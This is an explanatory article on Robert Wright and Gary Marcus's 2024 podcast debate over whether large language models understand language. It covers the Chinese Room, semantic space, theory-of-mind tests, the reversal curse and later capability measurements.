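# Robert Wright and Gary Marcus on what AI understands and how to regulate it

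## Who are Robert Wright and Gary Marcus, and what did they record together?

"Does AI Understand Things?" is an hour-long conversation between Robert Wright, an American journalist, and Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. They recorded it in February 2024 for Wright's podcast, Nonzero. Its main subject is the large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a program learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Wright thought these models already had some elements of understanding, but Marcus thought they had a poor understanding of what their words mean and that AI researchers had relied too heavily on a single method. Both worried about how companies were developing the technology.

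### The two men

Wright writes about evolution, religion and psychology for general readers. His books include *The Moral Animal*, *The Evolution of God*, *Why Buddhism Is True* and *Nonzero*. The last title comes from game theory, where the players in a non-zero-sum game can all gain or all lose together. Wright argues in the book that biological evolution and human history have both tended to create more of these situations. He later used the name for his newsletter and podcast.

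He also co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a website of filmed conversations. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2009) explained in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* that two people picked a topic, talked by phone while each filmed their own side, and uploaded the recordings. They could talk for an hour and did not have to speak in soundbites. Wright's own programme there was The Wright Show, which he has since renamed Nonzero. His conversation with Marcus follows the old format, with two people discussing one topic for about an hour.

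When Wright spoke to Marcus, he was writing a book about AI, which Simon & Schuster published in 2026 as *The God Test*. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Wright argues that AI is a turning point on the scale of the whole history of life, and that coping with it will require new forms of international governance and a wider moral outlook. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, in a review also titled *The God Test*, found the book intriguing but unconvincing. Wright discussed the book with Michael Shermer (2026) in *Are We Building a God?*, and they spent part of the episode on whether an AI understands what it says, which was also a subject of the 2024 recording.

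Marcus came to AI from the study of the human mind. The physicist Sean Carroll notes in *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense* that Marcus took his doctorate in cognitive science at MIT. He is now professor emeritus at New York University. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) is about what neural networks can and cannot explain about human thought. In *Kluge* (2008), he describes the mind as a clumsy patchwork that evolved from whatever was available. *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is about how to build AI that people can trust.

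Marcus has also run companies in the field. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Gary Marcus* lists two that he founded, Robust.AI and Geometric Intelligence. The second was a machine learning business, which Uber bought in 2016. So Marcus is willing to use machines that learn from data, but he objects to relying on them alone.

By the time of the recording, he was also a public figure in the debate over AI policy, having testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that companies had spent about half a trillion dollars on the premise that making models bigger would be enough to produce general intelligence, and that the premise had failed. In September 2026, on the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he gave PBS News an interview titled *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety,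 Gary Marcus says* (2026).

### The recording

Wright and Marcus talked on 13 February 2024, and Wright released the episode to the public on 22 February. Some subscribers evidently heard it earlier, because a listener commenting on it mentioned that another podcast, dated 19 February, had come out that morning.

It appears to be the only conversation that Wright and Marcus have recorded together. When Marcus discussed *Kluge* on Bloggingheads.tv in April 2008, he spoke with Zimmer rather than Wright. Zimmer announced the episode on his blog (Zimmer (2008), in *The Haphazard Mind*).

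Wright had been asking guests about machine understanding for some time. In June 2023 he recorded *How Does AI Work?* (2023) with Timothy Nguyen of Google, who thought chatbots were more than "stochastic parrots", a common phrase for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. *The Alien Mind of AI* (2024), with the psychologist Steven Pinker, followed a few months after the Marcus episode. Judging by listeners' reactions, Marcus disagreed with Wright more directly than any other guest about what goes on inside a language model.

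The chapter list that Wright (2024), in *Does AI Understand Things?*, published with the episode shows how they spent the hour.

| Starts at | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Marcus's background and place in the field | 1 min 17 s |
| 1:17 | Whether Marcus's views on AI are paradoxical | 7 min 31 s |
| 8:48 | Wright's case that the Chinese Room argument is dead | 10 min 13 s |
| 19:01 | Whether language models have shown theory of mind | 7 min 5 s |
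| 26:06 | What a model's "semantic space" amounts to | 5 min 30 s |
| 31:36 | Whether a model's representations map onto the real world | 9 min 16 s |
| 40:52 | Whether anyone can or should slow AI development | 10 min 51 s |
| 51:43 | Marcus's charge that the field is myopic | 2 min 42 s |
| 54:25 | The future of AI, and whether it is symbolic | 5 min 40 s |

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 to show that following rules for manipulating symbols is not the same as understanding them. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, feels or sees. Semantic space is Wright's term for the many-dimensional map in which a model places words of similar meaning close together. The paradox in the second chapter is probably that Marcus thinks language models are both unreliable and dangerous, which can sound contradictory,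 although an unreliable machine can be dangerous when people rely on it.

Wright and Marcus spent more than half the conversation on understanding and meaning (about 25 minutes) and theory of mind, a special case of the same dispute (another seven). They spent about 11 minutes on slowing AI down, and about eight in total on the narrowness of the field and the symbolic alternative. The recording therefore covers their views on what models understand in much more detail than their views on what governments should do.

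Nobody seems to have published a full transcript. Besides the audio and the chapter list, three written sources of varying quality record what Wright and Marcus said or thought.

The blogger Bill Benzon transcribed one passage of Marcus speaking, from about 53 minutes into the conversation, and posted it in New Savanna's *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024). Marcus complained that about 95 per cent of people in AI were working with one design, the transformer, and that the money and the graduate students had followed. He told Wright he had never seen a field "as intellectually narrow". He also predicted that by 2030 people would look back and see that the field should have tried other approaches sooner.

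Wright set out his side in a companion essay, *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, published in Nonzero on the day of the public release. The essay is the best guide to his reasoning, but in it he argues against Searle rather than recounting the conversation, and he hardly addresses Marcus's replies. One reader objected in the comments at Nonzero that Marcus had offered a series of counterexamples and Wright had addressed only one.

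The comments on the episode, including Wright's replies, are another source. Most of the people who wrote at length took a side, and several sided with Marcus, so their summaries are not neutral. They are still useful where they agree on a detail. For instance, two listeners separately mention Marcus's story of a self-driving car that drove into an aircraft, so he almost certainly told it. Other examples are less certain, because some commenters also read Marcus's newsletter and did not always distinguish what he wrote there from what he said on the podcast. Wright's replies are more reliable, at least about himself. He told one critic that he had stressed the semantic map in the conversation, and that anybody who left it out was not answering him (Wright (2024)).

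### How a language model learns, and how symbolic AI differs

Much of the argument depends on how these programs work. A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, giving more weight to some connections than to others, and passes on a result. The strengths of the connections determine what the network does. They start out random, and training adjusts them, without a programmer setting any by hand. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these units.

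For a language model the training material is text, and the exercise is to guess the next word. (Real models work with pieces of words, but whole words are simpler to follow.) Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The network receives the first five words and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words. At the start "Paris" gets a probability of around 1 in 50,000, no better than "spoon". The training program then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word:

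error = −ln(1/50,000) ≈ 10.8

If the network had given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the error would have been about 0.1. For each connection, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have reduced the error, then adjusts all the strengths slightly in those directions. It then moves to the next piece of text. After an enormous number of these steps, the network gives "Paris" a high probability, even when the question is worded in many other ways. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a program can check, which turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions.

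Nobody enters the fact that Paris is the capital of France into the model. Whatever the model has in place of that fact is spread across a great many connection strengths, along with everything else it has learned. So researchers have to investigate a finished model almost as they would a natural object, and two informed people can disagree about what is in it.

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, explained its parts to Wright in *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*. A large transformer may have dozens of layers. Each contains an attention mechanism, which lets the calculation for one word draw on other words in the passage, followed by an older kind of neural network. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too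 big", attention lets the numbers for "it" take in information from "trophy". The model passes its results from one layer to the next as a list of numbers, typically 4,000 to 16,000 of them by Labenz's account. Wright and Marcus's argument about semantic space was about what such lists represent.

In symbolic AI, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer applies the rules to the facts. A rule might say that if X is a parent of Y, then Y is a child of X. Given that Ann is a parent of Ben, the program substitutes Ann for X and Ben for Y, and concludes that Ben is a child of Ann. It will do this correctly for any two names, including names that have never appeared together before. X and Y are variables, as in school algebra, and the title of *The Algebraic Mind* refers to this ability to apply a rule to any values its variables can take.

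The weakness is that somebody has to supply the rule and put the facts in the right form. This program can't use the sentence "Ben has his mother's temper, as Ann would be the first to admit" unless someone has also written rules for reading such sentences, and ordinary language has far too many turns of phrase for anyone to write rules for them all. A language model can handle the sentence easily, but it lacks the guarantee. It learned its patterns from examples, and nothing in its design ensures that a pattern that holds for common cases will hold for rare ones.

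When Searle wrote in 1980, rule-based programs of this sort dominated AI, and neural networks were, as Wright points out in his essay, a fringe pursuit. Wright emphasizes this because the man in the Chinese Room works from a book of rules that somebody else wrote, and a language model has no such book.

Marcus favours hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic, that combine the two approaches. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of ways to make computers write programs, includes an example from IBM in which each part of the system handles a task the other does badly. A neural network picks out the objects in a picture, and a second part receives those objects as symbols and reasons about them to answer questions about the scene. According to one listener, Marcus told Wright that such hybrids were probably the most promising way forward.

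### Where they part

Wright and Marcus both accepted that language models learn by adjusting connection strengths to predict text, and that the results were impressive and often wrong. They disagreed about what this training produces. Wright thought that in learning to predict words, a network builds internal structures that serve some of the functions understanding serves in a human brain. Marcus thought that it builds a very good record of how people use words, and that the difference between this record and understanding shows as soon as a question departs from the patterns in the training text.

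Besides disagreeing about what the models understand, Wright and Marcus disagreed about whether more training could remove those mistakes. Wright conceded in his essay that models failed at some reasoning that people find elementary, but he said computer scientists were working on it, and he expected the solutions to resemble what brains do. Marcus pointed out in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that nobody can tell a language model not to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact) and count on it to comply. He has argued that fixing such faults will take a new approach, not just more training data.

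## Do language models understand what they say?

Wright built his side of the argument around a thought experiment that he believed language models had refuted. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside push questions written in Chinese under the door, and he looks up the shapes and sends back whatever characters the rulebook prescribes. His replies are good answers, so the people outside wrongly conclude that somebody in the room understands Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position as the man, because it only applies rules to symbols according to their shape.

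### Searle's argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was answering Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who believed his programs understood the simple stories they answered questions about. In 1984 Searle set out the argument in three premises: programs are purely syntactic (they handle symbols by form alone), minds have semantics (their thoughts have content), and syntax is not enough to produce semantics. He concluded that no program is enough to produce a mind. The room supports the third premise, because the man in it has all the syntax he could need and still doesn't know what the characters mean.

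Searle's critics most often reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that even if he memorized the rulebook, did every step in his head and walked out of the room, he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

Wright, by contrast, agrees that Searle's room contains no understanding but denies that a language model works like the room. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, and then Andy Clark, made a similar argument around 1990. They accepted Searle's conclusion about rule-based programs but thought he was wrong about neural networks.

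### Wright's definition

In his Nonzero essay, Wright sets consciousness aside. If "understanding" includes the experience of understanding, he says, nobody can tell whether an AI has it, and perhaps nobody ever will. He proposes that a system understands if it uses structures of information processing that are "functionally comparable" to those that matter for understanding in a human brain. Understanding in this sense has many elements, and a system can have some without the rest. Wright thinks language models have key elements of it and expects later models to have more.

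He doesn't think leaving consciousness out changes the subject. Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, although by 2010 Searle described it as part of what the argument had been about.

The definition is loose, and a reader commenting at Nonzero asked how anyone could compare two structures functionally, let alone measure the result. Wright replied by pointing to the example his essay was built around. He argued that a brain and a language model both have to turn symbols into some representation of meaning before they can handle language intelligently, and that both do. But this only shows that the brain and the model do the same job. They might do it in very different ways, and one might do it much less well.

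### Semantic space

Wright's example was semantic space, which he explains with a graph of animals. One axis is lethality and the other is speed. He puts the rattlesnake at (8,3), the tiger at (10,10) and the scorpion at (5,2). Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances:

rattlesnake to scorpion: √((8 − 5)² + (3 − 2)²) = √10 ≈ 3.2

rattlesnake to tiger: √((8 − 10)² + (3 − 10)²) = √53 ≈ 7.3

On this map, the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. A language model builds a similar map in training, but with thousands of dimensions, and on it "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright compares a word's position to what a person could tell you about a tiger, such as that it has four legs and striped fur, runs fast and kills large animals. Each of these properties could in principle be a dimension. So Wright thinks Searle's description of computers as having "only a syntax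 but no semantics" doesn't fit a language model.

The distances capture degrees of similarity, but only in the traits the axes record. By lethality alone, the rattlesnake (8) is closer to the tiger (10) than to the scorpion (5), but adding speed reverses the order. A single distance also doesn't show what kind of difference it measures. The rattlesnake and the tiger are 7.3 apart, mostly because of speed, but only their coordinates show that. No position on the graph can express the fact that a rattlesnake bites when someone steps on it, because that is an event, and a model needs more than a map of single words to represent it.

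The map also leaves out what the words refer to. Suppose someone replaces the three names with unfamiliar symbols and erases the labels on the axes. Every distance stays the same, but you can no longer tell which symbol means "tiger", or even that the map is about animals. If the map were very large, you might match its overall shape to one you already had for English. But then you would be supplying the connection to real animals yourself, which is close to what Searle thought people do whenever they read a computer's output.

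### Intentionality and the camera

Philosophers call the missing property intentionality, or aboutness. A thought about an apple has it, but Searle denied that a computer's symbols have it. Wright anticipates that a defender of Searle could grant that the model places "apple" nearer to "banana" than to "Appalachia" and still object that this only relates words to other words.

Wright answers by citing models that also process images. If you point a phone at an apple and ask what it is, the model will identify it, tell you it is a fruit and suggest desserts to make with it. Wright concludes that such a model connects words to things as well as to each other. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) draws the same distinction in more technical terms, separating relational grounding, which concerns the relations among words or internal states, from referential grounding, which ties them to things.

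Searle answered a version of this argument in 1980, and Wright's essay doesn't address his answer. Critics had suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras, so that it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing one. Searle replied by adding to the room a ticker tape that prints digits which, unknown to the man, come from a video camera. The man now has more symbols to process but still has no idea what any of them mean, so Searle argued that a sensor gives a computer only more syntax.

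The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this reply was too quick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the right causal connections to the world might give symbols their meaning, and that a connection running through a man in a room is not the right kind. One could add that a brain never receives an apple either, only nerve signals from the eyes. Searle would say that brains have biological powers that programs lack, but the Chinese Room doesn't establish that.

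Wright has a good case that language models contain something Searle's rulebook lacks. But he goes too far in saying Searle's argument has been refuted, because someone who accepts Searle's reply about the camera will say the same about a model that processes images.

### Can a model work out what someone else believes?

Wright had been impressed by language models since at least the spring of 2023, when he tried GPT-4 on a small social puzzle. He described the exchange in Nonzero's *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!* A student answers a question in class, and the teacher says he has heard worse answers but can't remember when. Wright asked GPT-4 what another student, who is attracted to the humiliated student's girlfriend, might feel. The first of its five suggestions was schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Wright took this as a sign of a fairly subtle grasp of human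 nature, which nobody had deliberately built in.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 also listed opportunism, sympathy, indifference and anxiety, so its answers covered most of what the student could feel. Still, the first two answers depend on the romantic rivalry, so the model had used the relevant detail. According to two listeners, Marcus rejected the example in the 2024 recording. One said he argued that this was just another statistical correlation, since onlookers often enjoy someone's embarrassment.

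In Wright's *Transcript of "A Chat with ChatGPT-4"*, GPT-4 denied having a true theory of mind, attributed its answers to patterns in its training data, and said it had no subjective experience. Wright pointed out to it that a conscious AI would also deny being conscious if its training texts led it to. The same objection applies to the listeners who later quoted ChatGPT's denials against him, because a model's statements about itself are poor evidence either way.

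Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had tested the ability more systematically. His stories follow a design that psychologists use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend on the phone before she opens it. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate, and a model that ignores Sam's point of view gets the second wrong.

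Wright reported Kosinski's early scores, which reached 95 per cent for GPT-4. Kosinski then made the test much harder in response to reviewers. The revised version, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), has 40 tasks. Half involve misleading containers, and half involve objects that someone moves while another person is away. Each task has one story with a false belief and three close variants in which the belief is true, for instance because Sam looks in the bag first. Kosinski also reversed all four stories, swapping the popcorn and the chocolate, and asked two questions about each of the eight. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve the task. A model choosing at random between two words would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

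| Model | Tasks solved, early version | Tasks solved, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 75% |

GPT-4 scored 75 per cent, about the same as six-year-olds. It did better on the tasks about containers (90 per cent) than on those about moved objects (60 per cent).

Marcus and Ernest Davis had objected to the early version within weeks. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, which Marcus (2023) published in his newsletter, they argued that psychologists had written about these tests so often that the answers were probably in the training text. They wrote that GPT-3 had "almost certainly read about this experiment again and again and again" (quoted in a note by the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023), *How Not to Test GPT-3*) and that it "may have memorized" the answers (quoted in Gilson (2023), *Are A.I. Text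 Generators Thinking Like Humans*).

They also offered counterexamples, some of them shaky. In one, Anne leaves a bookmark in a novel, and her brother moves the bookmark while she is out. ChatGPT failed to give the page where Anne had left it. A reader objected that Anne might look at the book when she came back, and that people use bookmarks so they don't have to remember the page. When the reader reworded the question so that Anne couldn't see the bookmark, ChatGPT answered correctly.

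Kosinski replied that he had used new stories. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. A model might have memorized similar stories, but it would still have to adapt the answers to the reversed versions and to the ones where Sam knows the truth.

The revised scores suggest that Marcus and Davis were right to distrust the early results, though not necessarily because of memorization. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski improved the stories, and to 20 per cent when he added the true-belief variants. A model can pass the original test by assuming that the character is always mistaken, but this shortcut fails when the character has looked in the bag. GPT-4's score fell far less, so neither memorization nor that shortcut explains most of it. Kosinski acknowledged that both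 explanations probably account for some of the answers. He had the revised results by November 2023, three months before Wright and Marcus spoke.

### What Marcus said about words and the world

This account of Marcus's side of the 2024 argument relies mostly on listeners' comments under Wright's episode. One listener wrote that Marcus kept returning to the point that a language model doesn't know anything about how the world works. Another said that he compared the models to autocomplete and used several examples to distinguish repeating language from reasoning about what it describes. The two accounts agree on his main claim, that knowing which words go together is not the same as knowing about the world.

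Two recent papers make this case in more detail. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns patterns in what people say about the world but has no direct access to the world itself. A person can check "snow is white" by looking at snow, but on this account a language model can only compare the sentence with other sentences.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that training on existing text teaches a model how likely an event is given what has been observed, while planning an action requires knowing how likely the event is if someone takes that action. For example, a storm is likely when the barometer has fallen, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than on any other day. The difference is real, but text also contains many reports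 of what happened when people did things, including the results of experiments. The paper also concedes that a system built to model the world could learn false causes if it only observed and never acted.

One listener asked Wright to imagine a society whose books explain mathematics correctly, but where everyone believes that 2 + 2 = 5. A model trained on those books would recite the principles and then answer "5". The listener thought this showed that the model hadn't learned the principles. But a child who grew up there would also say "5". The child might eventually notice the mistake by counting pebbles, and one would have to test whether a model could notice it by working from the principles.

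### Is this only a dispute about a word?

A listener told Wright that understanding requires awareness, and therefore subjective experience. Wright replied that this definition was fine but left nothing useful to debate, since nobody knows how to detect experience in a machine. He said he was agnostic about whether the models had subjective experience.

The critic who had left out the semantic map kept describing the models as statistical pattern-matchers. When Wright brought up the map, the critic answered that it consists of those statistical patterns and that "semantic space" was jargon. On this point, the two men accepted much the same facts about the models but disagreed about whether the word "semantics" applied.

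Another reader suggested judging understanding by behaviour alone, so that someone understands a thing if they can predict it in new circumstances. Wright rejected this at Nonzero, observing that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun agree about what language models can do but disagree about whether they understand. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can say what the models understand without first deciding what understanding is, and narrows the question to how they represent the meanings of words and sentences.

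Wright and Marcus, though, would still disagree about a factual question that researchers can investigate, even if both men stopped using the word "understand". The question is whether a model's internal numbers represent things in the world and help to produce its answers, or mostly record how people write.

### Looking inside the models

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives two conditions for saying that a model contains a "world model". Researchers must be able to recover some property of the world behind the data from the model's internal numbers, and those numbers must help to cause its predictions. Researchers test the first condition by training a simple program, called a probe, to read the property off the numbers. Because a probe may find information that the model never uses, they also alter the numbers and see whether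 the predictions change.

In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Their probe could read off which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered the model's internal numbers to represent a different position, it began to predict moves that were legal in that position. A network trained only on sequences of symbols had built something like a board and was using it. This counts against the idea that learning to predict symbols can produce only a record of which symbols go together. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and ordinary text describes a much larger one, incompletely and with mistakes.

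Models trained on ordinary language provide similar evidence. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews studies that found geographical coordinates inside them, along with a rudimentary grasp of some physical concepts. It also lists failures to keep track of a changing situation and to reason about causes over several steps. It cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. The model almost always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and the model did much worse when the researchers forced detours.

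The 2026 study of in-context representations examines whether a model can work out a small world from observations in the prompt and then use it for a different task. According to its title, a few worked examples get models to use what they have represented. If so, a model may sometimes represent a situation correctly but fail to use that representation, so a wrong answer would not prove that it was missing.

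On this evidence, Wright was right that the models learn more than which words go together, and Marcus was right that what they learn can be patchy and that a fluent answer can hide the gaps.

Some critics would not count any of this as understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a world model, however rich, has significance only because people interpret and use it. If that is correct, no probe could find meaning inside a machine. This view is close to Searle's, and better experiments won't settle whether it is right.

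In 2024, one of Wright's listeners urged him to talk to Emily Bender, the linguist who coined the term "stochastic parrot". She and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means. Wright later debated Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, her co-author on *The AI Con*, in an episode that Bloggingheads.tv listed on 27 January 2026. According to Wright's chapter list for the episode, *The Case Against AI*, they spent about six minutes on parrots, Chinese rooms and semantics, ten on whether language models are really black boxes, and three on whether AIs "understand" things. Wright's position had, if anything, hardened since he spoke to Marcus. His 2024 essay claimed only that language models had some of the elements of understanding, but when Lawfare interviewed him about *The God Test*, the host told listeners that Wright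 thinks today's models genuinely understand.

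## Do the models' mistakes show a limit of the method?

Marcus's case against machine understanding rested mostly on mistakes. He gave Wright one example after another of an AI system getting something wrong that most people would get right, and he thought the mistakes had a common cause. His argument, which he has made in various forms since the 1990s, goes roughly like this:

1. Neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples, and fail unpredictably on cases that don't.
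2. The world keeps producing unfamiliar cases, however many examples a developer collects.
3. A rule with variables in it, like a rule of algebra, works on unfamiliar cases as well as on familiar ones.
4. So reliable AI needs symbolic methods as well as neural networks.

### How Marcus arrived at the argument

In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, an interview with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus traced the argument to experiments he ran in 1998. In the simplest, he trained a network to return whatever binary number it was given. Every number in the training set ended in the same digit. The network learned those numbers and could copy most new ones with that ending, but it failed on numbers that ended in the other digit.

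If the training numbers all ended in 0, training would only have pushed the last output unit towards 0, so the network would tend to turn 0111 into 0110. A person who had seen the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus thinks of the training examples as a cloud of points. A network can interpolate, or fill in answers between the points, but it can't reliably extrapolate beyond the cloud.

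By 2018 Marcus had ten criticisms of deep learning. In *Deep Learning*, he conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but real data are always limited. He wrote that people can learn an abstraction from a definition, and that deep learning had no way of doing this. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21, for example, you can say at once whether your best friend has one.

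He also cited experiments in which trained networks did much worse after small changes to their task. A network that had learned the brick-breaking video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, the average score of 16 models fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

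Some of these criticisms are out of date. A current language model can use the word "schmister" correctly if the prompt includes its definition. But Marcus wanted researchers to add other techniques to deep learning, not to give it up.

Four months before he spoke to Wright, Marcus offered arithmetic as evidence that more data would not help. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a model that still got multiplications wrong after its developers had trained it on 50 million records of worked arithmetic. He wrote that a success rate of 70 per cent would be excellent for free throws in basketball but useless for multiplication, because 47,323 × 19,223 is 909,690,029 and a close answer is still wrong.

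### Tom Cruise's mother

The best-documented example Marcus used with Wright comes from *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the children, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though they gave it ten attempts at each question and counted one right answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name.

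This result is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI might have trained the model to be cautious about private individuals. So they also ran a controlled experiment with invented people. They wrote 30 facts with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first, then reworded each fact 30 times without changing the order. They trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and asked it questions in both directions.

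| Order in the training sentences | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when it reversed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who had directed the film, the model gave Daphne Barrington no higher a probability than any other name from the list. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts stated in both orders didn't help.

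Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how training works. When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the program adjusts the connection strengths to make the description more probable after her name. Nothing in that step makes her name more probable when the description comes first. The same models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they could draw the inference, but training had stored the fact in a form they could use in only one direction.

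Several of Wright's readers thought this mistake was quite human. One at Nonzero pictured Tom Cruise as a large balloon in the mind with many facts attached, including his mother's name, and thought it was hard to get from one of those facts back to him. Another found it easier to name a state from its capital than a capital from its state. Berglund and colleagues make a similar comparison with reciting the alphabet backwards, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models. People find backward recall harder, but the models did no better at it than chance.

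Later work supports part of Marcus's argument and weakens another part. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of words, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders. More data of the same kind is therefore a poor fix, as Marcus would expect. They found that training the model on the text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, worked better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a language model trained on a different task, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test on which Meta's Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

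None of these remedies added a symbolic component. The reversal curse was a fault of left-to-right word prediction, and researchers could reduce it by changing how the network learned. To support his conclusion, Marcus needs a fault that no change to the network or its training will fix, not just one that extra data won't fix.

### Invented facts, long sums, elephants and a jet

One listener, commenting under Wright's episode, went through other examples he associated with Marcus and thought most of them showed failings that people share.

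Two of the mistakes were hallucinations, in which a model invented a pet chicken for Marcus and a car crash for Elon Musk. The listener replied that nobody had told the model its answer had to be true, and that people bluff too. But people who ask a question don't usually add that they want a true answer. Another listener mentioned Air Canada, which had recently been held liable for a discount that its chatbot made up. Hallucination fits Marcus's account of what the models learn, because a false sentence can resemble human writing as closely as a true one.

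Another example was long addition. Models could recite the method for adding two ten-digit numbers but couldn't carry it out. The listener pointed out that most people couldn't do it in their heads either, and that the newest version of GPT-4 could get the answer by writing and running a short program. It correctly gave 9,576,105,326 + 3,827,630,678 as 13,403,736,004.

When someone asked for a picture of a room with no elephants in it, the result included elephants. The mistake came from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, not from the language model. GPT-4 easily wrote a limerick with no elephants in it, and a second listener complained that Marcus had confused the two kinds of system.

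The Tesla that hit a jet wasn't running a language model either. The crash is a good example of what Marcus says about neural networks in general, since aircraft rarely appear on roads. He told Greene that Teslas had also run into stopped emergency vehicles about ten times. But neither the Tesla nor the elephants can show whether a language model understands words.

The first listener also objected more generally that almost everything people ask a language model is outside its training text, because most sentences are new, yet the models answer many such questions sensibly. In the experiment with binary numbers, anyone can see which cases are unfamiliar. That is much harder when the training text is a large part of the internet, and people may be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever the model got wrong must have been unfamiliar.

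The Tower of Hanoi puzzle provides a fairer test, because its difficulty rises in a known way. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten, but the same rule solves every version. Apple researchers found in 2025 that models solved the small versions and failed completely on larger ones. Marcus responded with an essay that Communications of the ACM published as *A knockout blow for LLMs*.

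The title overstates the result. A model that made each move correctly 99 per cent of the time would finish the 7 moves on about 93 per cent of attempts, but the 1,023 moves on only about one attempt in 30,000. So failing at the long version doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, though it does mean nobody should trust the model to apply it.

### What happened after 2024

Wright admitted the Tom Cruise failure in his essay, but he expected later models to acquire more elements of understanding. Many people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but Wright evidently thought the disappointment was overdone. His conversation with the psychologist Paul Bloom, *Feeling the GPT-5* (Wright, 2025), includes a chapter of about nine minutes titled "Bob deflates the GPT-5 deflation" and about three minutes on how much hallucinations matter.

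Capabilities have since grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

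This is strong evidence that the models had not reached a wall. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and a worker who failed that often would be hard to employ. Still, a model that completes half of the day-long tasks will usually complete far more of the short ones, so progress on long tasks is some evidence of better reliability on short ones.

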